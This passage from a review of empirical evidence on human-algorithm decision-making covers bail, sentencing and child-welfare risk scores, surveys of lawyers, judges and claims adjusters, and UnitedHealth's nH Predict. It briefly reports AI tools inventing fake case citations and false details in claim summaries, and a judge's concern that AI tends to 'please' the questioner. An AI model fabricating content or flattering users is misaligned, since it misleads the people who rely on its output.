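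When teams saw the score, they seem to have chosen better among families with similar scores. They did not investigate more families, or more of the children with high scores. Investigators found injuries on about 11% of the children they visited when the team had seen the score, compared with 6% when it hadn't. Children whom the teams decided not to investigate also came to less harm later if the team had seen the score, although the evidence for this was weaker (p < 0.1).

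When teams had the score, they more often mentioned siblings and custody in their notes, and used words such as "new" and "prior". Grimon and Mills suggest that the score helped by letting teams concentrate on what had changed instead of piecing together a family's history. The benefit was almost entirely in complicated cases, such as those where teams expressed uncertainty in their notes.

### Did the teams beat the score?

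The agency could not legally use the score alone to decide which children to investigate, so Grimon and Mills estimated what would have happened if it had done so while investigating the same share of children. They assumed, in the score's favour, that children whom the teams investigated but the score would not have selected would have been no worse off without an investigation. For children whom only the score would have selected, they tried a range of possible benefits from an investigation.

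Under realistic benefits, the teams with the score did slightly better than this best case for the score alone, but the difference was not statistically significant. The paper describes people and the algorithm as complementary. That may well be true, since the best case favours the score, but the trial doesn't establish it.

The score is also a weak benchmark for the teams because it doesn't take the allegation into account. A child with no history and a clear report of sexual abuse could get a low score, even though state law requires an investigation. A language model given both the allegation and the family's history might be much harder for the teams to outperform.

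The results on race are even less certain. When teams did not have the score, they investigated Black children with below-median scores far more often than other children with similar scores. This gap largely disappeared when teams had the score, but the whole sample included only about 170 Black children. The paper also reports smaller differences in harm between advantaged and disadvantaged groups, but these changes are not statistically significant. An earlier draft said they were, because of an error in using the statistical software.

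### Why the two trials might differ

The Colorado workers knew the allegation, which the score left out, but the Dane County judge also heard things that the formula left out, so private information doesn't explain the difference by itself. In both places, officials could look up nearly everything the score used. The Colorado tool probably saved more effort, because it condensed hundreds of facts about a household, while a judge can take in a short criminal record without much help.

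The Colorado score also separated high and low risks well. It implied a chance of removal below 0.5% for a child who scored 1 and 48% for a child who scored 20. The decision may also have mattered more than in Dane County, because a home visit might protect a child, whereas cash bail there seems to have changed few people's behaviour.

Group discussion might have helped too. Somebody on a team of five can object to the score or point out what it omits, while a judge with a few minutes per case has less chance to reconsider. Grimon and Mills found larger fairness benefits on some measures in bigger teams, but they did not assign team sizes at random.

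Learning is a less likely explanation. The Colorado workers also saw scores for only some families, so they could have carried lessons from one case to the next. The reduction in harm was about the same in each of the first three quarters of the sample, so decisions made without the score did not appear to be catching up. The reduction disappeared in the last quarter, for which the researchers had little time to observe hospital visits.

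## Observational studies of judges and benefits adjudicators using tools

Many courts give each case to whichever judge is on duty, which is close to assigning it at random. Judges on the same shifts see similar defendants, so any consistent difference in how those defendants behave after release should come from the judges' decisions. Researchers have used such records to estimate what would have happened if a model had made the decisions, and whether judges who can override a model do better than the model alone.

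### What lenient judges reveal

Researchers can partly overcome the selective labels problem by using a lenient judge's cases. Suppose a lenient judge and a strict judge each see 1,000 similar defendants. The lenient judge releases 900, of whom 135 miss court or are arrested again. The strict judge releases 800, of whom 116 do. A researcher can use a model to pick the 100 riskiest of the lenient judge's 900 and count them as jailed, which leaves 800 released. If 40 of those 100 did miss court or were arrested again, 95 failures remain among the 800. That is 21 fewer than under the strict judge, with the same number of people jailed, and the researcher knows every outcome used in the comparison.

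*Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2017) built on this idea to compare bail judges with a machine-learning model. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, the results published in 2018 showed that the model could have cut crime (mostly failure to appear in court) by up to 24.7% with the same number of people in jail, or cut detention by up to 41.9% with no more crime. In either case, it could also have reduced racial disparities. These results come from simulations of the model deciding alone, compared with judges deciding without it. They would predict the effect of giving judges the model's score only if the judges always followed it.

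The judges did worst with high-risk defendants. They released people with a 75% predicted risk at nearly the same rate as people with a 48% risk. Stricter judges jailed more people at every level of risk instead of concentrating their extra detentions on the riskiest defendants. The current charge seems to have misled the judges. They tended to release high-risk people accused of something minor and to treat low-risk people accused of something serious as dangerous.

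A second model, trained to imitate the judges instead of predicting misconduct, also did better than the judges. Such a model learns a judge's usual policy and leaves out the judge's departures from it in individual cases. If those departures had reflected useful facts missing from the data, the model should have done worse than the judges. Kleinberg and colleagues conclude that judges were treating noise as information.

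A judge may release a risky defendant because keeping a parent at home seems worth some risk, so such a release is not always a mistake. Ashesh Rambachan reanalysed the same data in 2024 with weaker assumptions about what judges were trying to achieve. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, he estimated that at least 20% of the judges made systematic mistakes in predicting misconduct. Replacing judges with a model only where they made such mistakes gave better results than leaving every decision to them. When the model made every decision, the results were better or worse depending on how much weight each kind of error was given.

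Partial replacement is a kind of routing that gives the model the cases people reliably misjudge. An insurer could use it for the types of claim where closed files show a consistent error by its adjusters, without having to decide whether the model is better in general.

### Judges who override a score

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied 62 bail judges in a large mid-Atlantic city who decided 37,855 cases from October 2016 to March 2020 with the help of a printed report. The report recommended release or detention and showed two risk scores from 1 to 6, which a simple points system calculated from facts such as age, criminal record and pending charges. The judges overrode 12% of the recommendations to release and 54% of those to detain, or 18% overall.

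The researchers compared each judge with the score at that judge's own release rate. For a judge who released 80% of defendants, the benchmark was the misconduct expected among the 80% with the lowest scores. Without this step, a judge who agreed with the score about who was risky but preferred to jail more people would look more accurate than she was. Judges had jailed some of the low-scoring defendants, so the researchers estimated how those people would have behaved if released by extrapolating from the judges who released nearly everyone.

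By this measure, 90% of the judges did worse than the score alone would have done. On average, their overrides raised misconduct among released defendants by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%. The other 10% did better. A machine-learning model would have beaten about 95% of the judges, but it was only 0.4 points better than the simpler points-based score.

The study compares judges who used the score with the score alone. It includes no judges working without the score, so it can't establish complementarity even for the best 10% of judges, who might have done just as well by themselves. The Dane County judge, who did better than the score alone, may have resembled this minority, though the two places also used different scores.

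Angelova and colleagues also report that 69% of the judges did worse than they would have by releasing the same number of people at random. This figure is much less certain than the 90%. Its standard error is 14 points, so the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 40% to 97%. It also depends on an estimate that 14.7% of all defendants would have misbehaved if released, compared with 15.9% of those the judges did release. That 1.2-point difference is only slightly larger than the standard error of the 14.7% estimate.

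### What the better judges knew

The researchers divided the 62 judges into two groups to see how the better ones differed from the rest. The "better" group contains every judge with more than a 10% chance of having beaten the score, so it probably includes some who didn't.

| | Better judges | Other judges |
|---|---|---|
| Misconduct compared with the score alone | 1.5 points lower | 3.5 points higher |
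| How often they overrode the score | About the same | About the same |
| Facts outside the score that made them more inclined to detain than the other group | A violent charge involving an adult; an official's warning, for example of a threat to a witness | No telephone number; an address in another state |
| Conditions they used more | Drug treatment, supervision, no contact with the victim | Money bail |
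| Factors they ranked higher in a survey | Mental health, substance abuse, finances | Race and other demographic facts |

Both groups used the facts that went into the score in much the same way, but they differed in how they used other information. The violent charges and official warnings helped predict misconduct, while a missing telephone number and an out-of-state address were not particularly predictive.

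The weaker judges also reacted more to events unrelated to the defendant. After hearing a case in which someone else had been arrested for a serious violent crime while on release, they became much more likely to jail low-risk defendants. Misconduct rates didn't detectably change. An adjuster who has just been fooled by a staged accident might likewise treat the next few honest claimants more harshly.

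These examples explain only part of the gap. The weaker judges raised misconduct by 3.5 points, and the researchers could attribute about one point of that to consistent use of the facts in the report, including those the score left out. Most of the rest seems to be inconsistency. Telling judges to ignore telephone numbers might therefore help a little, but it wouldn't make them decide similar cases alike.

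Neither experience nor a law degree predicted which judges were better. Police work was the only background that did, with former officers about 25 percentage points less likely to be in the better group. Judges who did better in the first half of their cases also tended to do better in the second half, with a correlation of 0.64 after allowing for chance. But even with about 600 cases per judge, the estimates were generally too imprecise to grade individuals reliably. An employer that wanted to let only its best people override a model would need a great many known outcomes to identify them.

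### Virginia's sentencing score

The only lawful aim of bail judges in that city was to limit misconduct while releasing most people. Sentencing judges also consider what an offender deserves, so a departure from a risk score is harder to classify as a mistake. *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2019) studied a score that Virginia introduced statewide in July 2002 for people convicted of drug, theft and fraud offences. The score was meant to identify the 25% least likely to commit another felony, and it recommended probation or a shorter jail term for them instead of the usual sentence.

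Judges followed that recommendation in only 44% of the cases that received it. They could easily ignore it because the usual sentence still complied with the state's guidelines and needed no written explanation. Prosecutors were responsible for some of the cases in which it was not followed, since most convictions came from guilty pleas and the two sides had often agreed a sentence in advance.

The recommendation still had an effect. Offenders who scored just low enough to receive it were 6 percentage points less likely to be locked up than those who just missed it, and their sentences were about 23% shorter. But judges also became harsher with people who didn't get the recommendation, and the two changes cancelled out. Relative to offenders the score didn't cover, those it did cover were no less likely after 2002 to go to jail or prison or to commit new felonies. This comparison of judges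 with and without the score therefore shows no augmentation.

One reason is that judges didn't want to act on the higher scores given to young people. Being under 30 added 13 points to an offender's score, while five or more previous spells in adult custody added only nine. Judges have traditionally treated youth as a reason for leniency, and they continued to do so. In their *Online Appendix* (2023), Stevenson and Doleac compare offenders with the same score, guideline sentence and judge. Those under 23 received sentences about 23% shorter than those of older offenders.

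A judge who is lenient because she thinks a 19-year-old is less to blame than a 40-year-old hasn't made a prediction error, and a more accurate risk score wouldn't change her mind. Yet many of these lenient sentences would count as under-reliance if we evaluated them only by reoffending. In the published version, Stevenson and Doleac (2024) simulate what would have happened if judges had followed every recommendation, and find that fewer people would have been incarcerated but young offenders would have received longer sentences.

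Other departures are harder to defend. Black offenders received sentences about 13% longer than others with the same score, guideline sentence and judge. Tulane University's *AI sentencing cut jail time for low-risk offenders* describes a similar pattern in a separate study by Ho, who found that judges more often refused low-risk Black defendants the alternatives to custody that the tool recommended. Ho also concluded that following the recommendations reduces both incarceration and reoffending. This can be true even if introducing a score changes neither rate, because judges may follow the recommendations too seldom or offset them with harsher sentences elsewhere.

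Virginia's judges appeared to use the scores less over time, which Stevenson and Doleac take as a sign that the judges didn't find them useful. The scores predicted reconviction only weakly. In a random pair of offenders, one who was convicted again and one who wasn't, the reconvicted offender had the higher score 58% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. A machine-learning model that used many more facts reached only 59%. Judges therefore probably lost very little accuracy by using the scores less.

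The wider evidence on such tools is somewhat more favourable but not very reliable. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a meta-analysis in which Viljoen and colleagues combined 22 observational studies and found small reductions in both incarceration and reoffending. More than half of the studies had a serious risk of bias.

### Recommendations that protect the judge

A recommendation can affect a decision even if it gives the judge no information about risk. Virginia also had a score for sex offenders, which could only raise the top of the recommended sentencing range. Yet after the state introduced it, people convicted of rape became 5 percentage points less likely to be incarcerated, and their sentences fell by about 24%. Several judges told Stevenson and Doleac that they faced more trouble for releasing someone who reoffended than for locking up someone who wouldn't have. The researchers suspect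 that a judge who wanted to be lenient could now cite the absence of a high score as a second opinion.

That explanation is a guess, but a natural experiment in Kentucky supports it. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright studied bail judges who received an explicit recommendation in some cases but not in others. A lenient recommendation increased lenient decisions by 30–40% in marginal cases. McKay (2025), in *Who decides?*, an account of the research for the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, notes that decisions changed even where the predictions of risk had not. Judges had apparently not learned anything new about the defendant. Albright suggests that judges face milder consequences for a mistake if they followed a recommendation.

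*Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) found that judges facing re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote, then returned to normal soon afterwards. Defendants' misconduct hardly changed. Claims adjusters may face similar pressure from supervisors. If agreeing with the model protects an adjuster when a payment turns out to be wrong, she may follow it more often without trusting it more.

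### What an override rate can't show

In their March 2026 review, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that the evidence from courts does not suggest that judges over-rely on risk scores. Judges often override the scores, and receiving one changes their decisions only modestly. In Virginia, the scores' influence shrank over time. The reviewers think this should ease a common fear among lawyers that such tools cause automation bias.

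The evidence shows that judges do not always follow the score's recommendation. It is much weaker on whether they rely on the score too much, because that depends on which recommendations they follow rather than how many. Suppose two judges each decide 100 yes-or-no cases with a tool that is right in 80 of them, and each overrides it 20 times. If the first judge overrides only the wrong recommendations and the second overrides only correct ones, the first decides all 100 cases correctly and the second decides 60 correctly.

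| | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the tool | 80 | 80 |
| Tool's 20 errors: corrected | 12 | 2 |
| Tool's 20 errors: accepted | 8 | 18 |
| Tool's 80 right answers: wrongly overridden | 8 | 18 |
| Final decisions that were right | 84 | 64 |

Their override rates are identical, but Judge B accepts more than twice as many of the tool's errors and overrides more than twice as many of its correct predictions. A court that looked only at how often judges agreed with the tool would rate the two the same. This problem also arises in practice, since the better and weaker mid-Atlantic judges overrode the score about equally often.

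Agreement also doesn't always mean reliance. Judges in that city accepted 88% of the recommendations to release, but they released most people anyway. Some of the evidence that judges do respond to advice looks a little like automation bias. In the same city, the release rate fell by nearly 14 percentage points at the score where the recommendation switched from release to detain. A defendant just above that score is hardly more dangerous than one just below it, so the judges seem to have been reacting to the recommendation itself.

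None of these studies recorded the judges' views before they saw the score, so they can't show whether a judge was wrong to react in a particular case. The safest reading of the bail evidence is that harmful overrides were the larger problem in the one city where researchers measured their effect. Angelova and colleagues measured the net result of all the judges' decisions, so under-reliance in some cases could easily hide over-reliance in others.

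### Checking drafts in benefits cases

Benefits agencies have also tried getting second opinions on draft decisions. *Government by Algorithm*, a 2020 report by Engstrom, Ho and colleagues, describes the US Social Security Administration's Insight software, which reads draft rulings on disability claims and flags about thirty kinds of possible errors. For instance, a draft might find that a claimant can't lift more than ten pounds but list warehouse work among the jobs she could do.

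A person has already reached a decision and the software doesn't propose one of its own, so the judge has no recommended outcome to defer to. Automation bias is still possible, because a judge who has cleared every flag may feel that the draft is sound. A consistent draft can still be wrong, for example because the judge should have believed the claimant's account of her pain.

The number of errors flagged or fixed therefore doesn't show how many more claimants received the right decision. A study of human reviewers at another agency suggests how far apart these two numbers can be. The Board of Veterans' Appeals decides disputes over benefits for US veterans. For nearly fifteen years, it sent a random 5% of its judges' draft decisions to a team of full-time lawyers. If the lawyers found a legal error, they wrote to the judge, who could correct the draft before the Board issued it.

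Ho, Handan-Nader and colleagues compared the reviewed decisions with the rest in *Quality Review of Mass Adjudication* (2019), using nearly 600,000 cases from 2003 to 2016. Review made no appreciable difference to how often veterans appealed or how often the higher court overturned the Board's decisions. With so many cases, the estimates were precise enough to make a sizeable benefit unlikely.

On paper, the programme had much of what a second opinion needs. The reviewers were specialists who hadn't written the drafts, and they acted while a mistake could still be fixed. The researchers nevertheless conclude that the review was probably ineffective by design, and they blame the way the Board used the results. It reported the share of drafts that passed review as its accuracy rate, so a stricter standard would have caught more errors but made the Board look worse.

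This experiment compared one person's decisions with decisions checked by a second person, without a model. Software that checks drafts could fail for the same reason if the agency sets it to look only for errors the agency already counts. Social Security could test for this with a similar experiment, showing Insight's flags on a random share of drafts and comparing how often federal courts send back decisions with and without the flags.

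### Carrying the method over to claims departments

None of these court and agency studies covers insurance adjusters, and the finding that nine in ten judges did worse than a score may not apply to them. The bail judges generally decided from the printed report before hearing from anyone, at hearings that lasted less than five minutes. Adjusters often have more information. Hiring may be a closer parallel. Angelova and colleagues cite a study by Hoffman, Kahn and Li, who found that managers who more often overrode a recommendation made worse hires.

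An insurer that assigns claims in rotation could evaluate its adjusters with the method used to study judges. Each adjuster would see a similar mix of claims, so where a later award or audit shows the right amount, the insurer could compare the adjuster's payments with what the model alone would have paid. Because most claims settle, the insurer would have fewer known outcomes than a bail court and would find it even harder to rank individual adjusters.

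Adjusters' reasons for overriding a model may be easier to evaluate than the adjusters themselves. If adjusters recorded their reasons, the insurer could pool every override that cited a witness statement, for example, and see whether the adjuster's figure or the model's was closer to the eventual award. It might find that overrides usually improve on the model when the reason is "witness said no lights" but not when it is "claimant seemed evasive".

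## Surveys of how lawyers, judges and claims staff use predictions

Court records show what judges decided after seeing a risk score. Few law firms or insurers publish comparable records, so most evidence about how their staff use predictions comes from asking them. Surveys can show what people say they do, what they trust and what they complain about, but not whether decisions improved, because a lawyer who used a forecast doesn't know how the case would have gone without it.

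### Law firms

*Law Firms Are Using AI as Strategy Tool, Not for Reliable Forecasts* (Bardash, June 2026) reports a survey of AI and innovation leaders at 300 US law firms. Law.com Compass, a legal research service, asked them in early 2026 whether AI could accurately predict the results of cases. Some 62% said yes, with limitations; 17% said the tools weren't accurate enough; and 21% were unsure.

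These figures add up to 100%, so nobody gave an unqualified yes, though the survey may not have offered that answer. The respondents' jobs involve promoting AI within their firms, which probably makes them more favourable to it than the litigators who would act on a forecast. "Accurately" is also ambiguous. Lera and colleagues' model was much more accurate in its most confident forecasts than overall, so someone who knew its record could reasonably have answered either "yes, with limitations" or "not accurate enough".

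Bardash reports that lawyers seldom use AI to calculate the chance of winning. More often, they use its predictions to support their thinking about strategy or find weaknesses in it. Even this may be a fairly small part of their AI use. In Law360's *What Attorneys Really Think About AI* (2026), 70% of law-firm lawyers said they used AI at least weekly, but the four most common uses were research, correspondence, creating documents and summarising them.

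Lex Machina, which sells statistics on how courts, judges and lawyers have handled past cases, gets much more enthusiastic answers in its surveys. Its owner, LexisNexis (2026), reports that all 207 law-firm professionals in the latest survey agreed that such analytics add value to their practice. Only 44% of those at firms with 50 or fewer lawyers had used analytics in litigation, so more than half of that group agreed without having used them for that purpose.

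In the previous survey (LexisNexis, 2025), just over 95% of the 415 respondents agreed. If 5% of the profession still disagreed in 2026, the chance of all 207 people in a random sample agreeing would be about 1 in 40,000. Either opinion had shifted, or the second survey reached people who were more likely to agree.

Firms of all sizes said their main business use for analytics was pitching to clients or demonstrating expertise, so a firm can profit from buying forecasts that never change a decision. In a Blickstein Group survey described in Above the Law's *Stat(s) Of The Week* (2026), about two-thirds of the 213 respondents said their firm doesn't formally document efficiency gains from AI, even though hours saved are much easier to count than better settlements.

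### Confirming a view and challenging it

A lawyer can consult a model to see whether it supports her strategy (a confirming use) or to look for a reason to change it (a challenging use). She might ask for the same forecast in both cases, but the uses differ in what she does if the forecast doesn't support her strategy.

Los Angeles litigator Nathaniel Haas told Daily Journal (*Lawyers embrace litigation analytics but still rely on human judgment*, 2026) that analytics can reassure a lawyer that a motion is worth pursuing but never determine strategy by themselves. Suppose a lawyer gives a motion a 70% chance, then consults a model that uses separate evidence and is right 80% of the time, whichever way the court rules. She should raise her estimate to 90% if the model predicts success and lower it to 37% if it predicts failure. The reassurance is worth having only because the model might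 have predicted failure, and if she would file the motion regardless, the prediction can change her confidence but not her decision.

Confirmation is especially risky for a lawyer with optimism bias. Suppose a claimant's lawyer has five cases, each with a 52% chance of success, but she estimates 65% for each. Plaintiffs' lawyers were about this overconfident when researchers measured it. Her model's forecasts are unbiased but imprecise, and whenever she takes one seriously, she moves her estimate halfway towards it.

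| Model's forecast | She takes every forecast seriously | Only forecasts above hers | Only forecasts below hers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32% | 48.5% | 65% | 48.5% |
| 42% | 53.5% | 65% | 53.5% |
| 52% | 58.5% | 65% | 58.5% |
| 62% | 63.5% | 65% | 63.5% |
| 72% | 68.5% | 68.5% | 65% |
| **Average: 52%** | **58.5%** | **65.7%** | **57.8%** |

If a lawyer dismisses every forecast lower than her own, an unbiased model makes her slightly more optimistic than she was without it. She can always find a reason to dismiss one. For example, Haas rightly warns that a judge's record on a type of motion may mean little if it covers only a handful of cases, but an optimistic lawyer might remember this only when the record is unfavourable to her.

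Taking only the unwelcome forecasts seriously removes more than half of her bias, but this wouldn't suit every lawyer. Defence lawyers in the same research had little bias to remove, and the least confident lawyers underrated their cases. A lawyer who already underrates her cases will settle for too little if she heeds only unwelcome forecasts. A firm that doesn't know which way its lawyers err would do better to have them give every forecast some weight.

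Asking a language model for the weaknesses in a case produces a list instead of a number. The list may improve the brief without changing the lawyer's forecast. Litigators who had to name reasons they might fail were just as confident as those who didn't. A lawyer who fixes three weaknesses may even become more confident of winning, and she may be right to if they were the important ones.

A language model's answer can also depend on how the user phrases the question. In a survey discussed below, one federal judge worried about AI's inclination to "please" the person asking the questions. A firm could reduce this risk by describing the dispute neutrally and not telling the model which side the firm represents.

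Bardash mentions confirmation and challenge together, so the account doesn't show which is more common. Future surveys could ask lawyers when a forecast last made them change their advice to a client, and whether the new advice was more or less hopeful.

### Federal judges

In the most careful survey of judges, *Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts* (2026), Jaitley, Linna and colleagues emailed 502 judges in December 2025, chosen at random from a study population of 1,738 US federal judges. Of the 112 who replied, just over 60% had used an AI tool in their work, but only 22% used one weekly or daily.

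A survey asked judges what they used AI for, but its list of uses did not include predicting outcomes. Of the 110 judges who answered the question, 30% chose legal research, five (4.5%) said they used AI to inform decisions, and two (1.8%) said they used it to make them. Even if the judges who replied were typical of the rest, the true share using AI to inform decisions could be anywhere from about 2% to 10%.

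Judges may also have understood the categories differently. A judge who uses an AI tool to find the precedent that settles a motion has arguably let it inform the decision, but might tick only "conduct legal research". Fifteen judges reported using particular AI tools but then said they didn't use AI in their work. Jaitley and colleagues suggest that this may be an oversight or reflect how rarely those judges use AI. Some judges also didn't know whether their law clerks used AI, and a clerk's memo can shape a decision.

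The judges' comments include two examples of using AI for a second opinion. One judge, who was generally very concerned about AI, thought it might be useful for proposing other legal conclusions after the judge and clerks had reached their own. The judge would then be using AI to test a judgement formed without it. Another judge's clerk finished a memo and then, out of curiosity, asked an AI tool to write one on the same question. Ten of the 11 cases it cited were fake, but they couldn't have influenced the clerk's memo because she had written it first.

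A third judge worried that when editing other people's work they might miss a nuance that would have been obvious had they done the work themselves, and thought AI would multiply that risk. This is close to automation bias, though the judge was predicting it rather than reporting a case.

Outsiders often can't tell when a judge has used AI. *Uso de IA por juízes dispara, mas falta de transparência é lacuna* (Motta, 2026) reports figures from Brazil's National Council of Justice showing that only 5.5% of judges systematically disclose their use of AI, although use is rising fast. Without disclosure, researchers can't compare decisions made with and without AI. Courts don't seem to be collecting this evidence themselves. *Impact of AI on people seeking justice "not being measured"* (Jones, 2026) describes a UK review that found the justice system measures AI's effect on efficiency but not whether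 AI helps people with their legal problems.

### Funders and insurers' legal teams

No published survey seems to cover litigation funders that price cases with models. Their experience would be unusually informative because a funder invests its own money based on a forecast and eventually learns how much the case returned.

Reports on the other parties are mostly anecdotal. PYMNTS's *AI Is Making Litigation Profitable at Smaller Claim Sizes* (2026) says that claimants' firms use AI to identify the cases most likely to bring large jury awards, then concentrate their resources on them. Rabb's *The Big Data/AI 'Revolution' Is Driving up Verdicts, Settlements* (2026) links such tools to rising payouts. Larger awards wouldn't show that the firms were valuing cases more accurately, because a firm that takes on more serious injuries will win more per case even if its valuations are no more accurate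 than before.

Joel Raedeke, an executive at the claims-management company Crawford, told CLM, a claims-industry association, that Crawford's models flag claims likely to end in litigation, with reasons, so that staff can intervene early. The output often goes first to a supervisor or analyst, who decides what is credible and passes it on in ordinary conversation, without appealing to the model's authority.

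Having a supervisor review a model's suggestions first can stop bad advice before it reaches the adjuster. It could also increase over-reliance, because an adjuster may find it harder to reject a suggestion from her supervisor than one on a screen. If she doesn't know the suggestion came from a model, she may not think to mention a witness's phone call that the model had no record of.

Raedeke would fully automate simple claims only if the system were 100% reliable. No adjuster could meet that cautious standard either, so an insurer deciding whether to automate a type of claim needs to know how often its staff get those claims wrong.

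### What adjusters complain about

Claims adjusters seem to dislike AI more than workers in any other occupation in an analysis by Glassdoor, a website where employees review their employers. According to Claims Journal (2026), 98% of adjusters' comments about AI between June 2025 and May 2026 were critical, compared with 53% across all jobs and 81% in insurance.

The 98% figure covers only adjusters who posted a review and mentioned AI in it, so it doesn't show what share of all adjusters are critical of AI. If 50 of 1,000 reviews mentioned AI and 49 of those were critical, the figure would be 98%, even though fewer than 5% of reviewers had complained about AI. Claims Journal doesn't give the number of reviews.

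The way analysts classify comments also seems to matter. Axios' *When AI messaging outruns the implementation* (2026) describes another study of Glassdoor reviews, by the AIDE Institute, which tracks companies' use of AI. Reviews mentioning AI were most negative at companies whose leaders' claims went beyond what they had put in place, but only 27.5% of those reviews were negative. That is about half of Glassdoor's average for all jobs, so the two analyses probably counted different things.

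The complaints are more useful than the percentage. Reviewers quoted by Claims Journal objected to job losses, to employers tracking and forcing their use of AI, and to spending 15 to 20 minutes correcting mistakes that supervisors hadn't checked. Taylor (2026), in *You Know Who Really Hates AI?*, interviewed Ahmad Jackson, an adjuster whose employer had used AI to take the first report of each loss. The AI misclassified many claims and sent them to the wrong department. Jackson also found invented details in claim summaries, sometimes only after passing them on to claimants or their lawyers, who blamed him.

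Most of these complaints are about sorting, summarising and management, and few concern forecasts of what a claim is worth. But a summary that leaves out a broken wrist can distort both the adjuster's valuation and the model's, in which case neither is an independent check on the other.

Fear of losing work probably accounts for some of the hostility. Taylor reports that US employment of adjusters fell by 21% in the year to May 2026, and that Glassdoor's economist Chris Martin finds reviews become more critical of AI when workers expect layoffs. Adjusters can have a strong reason to mention the errors and still be right about them. The reviews alone don't show how common the errors are.

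Vendors' polls are weaker evidence still. Wisedocs, which sells AI that comes with human checking, surveyed 65 claims professionals with a trade publication in 2025 for *The 4x Trust Effect of Human Oversight*. Only 16% (about ten people) had medium or high trust in AI's output alone, but 60% (about 39) said they would if an expert validated it. Of the respondents, 58% either didn't use AI or weren't sure whether their organisation did. The poll measured how reassuring people find the idea of an expert check, but didn't test whether such checks catch errors.

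### Where answers and behaviour disagree

People who distrust AI may still over-rely on it. Jackson thought the tools made mistakes, yet he repeated some of them to claimants. An adjuster with a full caseload may not have time to check every summary, whatever she thinks of the software. So the 98% figure is poor evidence that adjusters reject good advice.

Users' approval of a tool is a poor guide to whether it helps them. Colorado's unemployment adjudicators rated their question-writing tool highly, but in a randomised trial they did just as well without it. Lawyers' reports that analytics help them win deserve similar caution, since litigators in one study remembered more successes than they had achieved.

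Professionals may also underestimate how much a recommendation affects them. Lawyers told the Daily Journal that analytics inform their judgement rather than replace it. Bail judges in one city often overrode a risk score, yet their release rate dropped sharply at the point where the score's recommendation switched from release to detention.

A law firm can check how its lawyers use a model by recording their forecasts before and after they see the model's forecast. If they move towards the model's forecast mainly when it is more optimistic than their own, they are using it for confirmation, even if they say they use it to challenge their views.

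## Case reports of failed human review, and laws that require it

Surveys record what people say about working with a model, while lawsuits, leaked records and official inquiries can show how long reviewers had to check its output and what happened to them if they disagreed with it. The best-documented cases involve two American health insurers and a state unemployment agency. These cases became public because something seemed to have gone wrong, so they can't show how often human review fails. Many of the allegations against the two insurers also remain unproven.

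### UnitedHealth's nH Predict

Older patients leaving hospital often need weeks of nursing and physiotherapy in a skilled nursing facility. Medicare Advantage insurers, private companies that provide Medicare benefits, review these ongoing stays and stop paying once they decide the patient no longer needs daily skilled care. Since July 2019, naviHealth, which UnitedHealth bought in 2020, has done this for UnitedHealth's plans with the help of a prediction tool, nH Predict.

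UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) explains that the nH Predict tool estimates how long a patient will stay, how much therapy she will need, how much function she will regain and where similar patients went afterwards. About 2,000 care coordinators, such as nurses and physiotherapists, can approve care but can't deny it. They refer doubtful cases to about 122 medical directors, who are physicians and can deny care. The company says these physicians apply Medicare's criteria to each patient and don't rely on nH Predict.

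Even on this account, the tool could affect denials. Coordinators use it to help choose the dates on which they review a patient's stay, and each review ends in an approval or a referral to a physician. If a prediction of 17 days leads a coordinator to review a patient on day 17 instead of day 24, a physician could end her coverage a week earlier without ever seeing the prediction. (UnitedHealth says coordinators set the dates using their own clinical judgement.)

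The reports of pressure on staff come from an investigation by the health news site STAT. According to KFF Health News' *Care Denials By UnitedHealth Were Driven By Algorithms, Staff Allege* (2023), STAT found that the company pushed medical staff to cut off payments in line with the tool's calculations. STAT's own summary, in the Online Journalism Awards' *Denied by AI*, adds that the company set a target of keeping stays within 1% of the predicted number of days and that employees who didn't comply risked losing their jobs.

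A 1% target leaves very little room to disagree with the predictions. If it applied to a coordinator with 50 patients, each predicted to stay 20 days, their stays could exceed the predicted total of 1,000 days by only ten. One patient who needed ten extra days would use up the allowance for all 50.

The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *Refusal of Recovery* (2024) examined how Medicare Advantage insurers restricted care after a hospital stay. According to an account of it filed with the North Dakota Legislature (2025), UnitedHealth denied 8.7% of requests for such care in 2019 and 22.7% in 2022, and its denial rate for skilled nursing homes rose ninefold.

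These figures don't isolate the effect of nH Predict, because naviHealth's staff and procedures arrived at the same time as the tool. They also cover requests made before care began, while the best-known complaints concern stays already under way. UnitedHealth says its physicians never relied on the tool to deny requests made before care began, and that coordinators stopped using it for those requests in May 2023. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations (2026) wrote to the company again in July 2026, citing new inspector-general reports in response to insurers' claims that they were making approval less burdensome.

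### The 90% error rate

The 90% error rate that news reports often give for nH Predict comes from a lawsuit filed in November 2023, according to Payerchin (2023) in *UnitedHealthcare used AI to deny patients' health insurance coverage, lawsuit says*. The lawsuit alleges that patients who appealed a denial won more than 90% of the time, but that only about 0.2% appealed.

Patients who appeal are a selected group, probably with stronger cases than those who don't. Out of 100,000 denials, a 0.2% appeal rate would give 200 appeals, of which patients would win 180. From the appeals alone, the share of all denials that were wrong could be anywhere from 0.18%, if every unappealed denial was correct, to 99.98%, if every unappealed denial was wrong.

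The 0.2% appeal rate is also doubtful. PBS gives the same rate for more than 49 million denials in 2021, but those figures seem to describe insurance sold on government marketplaces, not Medicare Advantage. Potter (2026), in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands*, reports that Medicare Advantage insurers denied 3.2 million requests in 2023. Patients appealed about 12% of those denials and won more than 80% of the appeals. If every reversal corrected a mistake, between roughly 10% and 98% of all the denials were wrong, depending on how many of the unappealed ones were. But some denials are reversed because the patient's doctor has sent records that the reviewer never had, not because the reviewer made a mistake.

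The tool predicts how many days a patient will need, and its error is the difference between that prediction and the number of days the patient needed. Even an accurate reversal rate wouldn't measure this error, because a wrongful denial is a failure of the whole decision process, including the physician who signed the denial.

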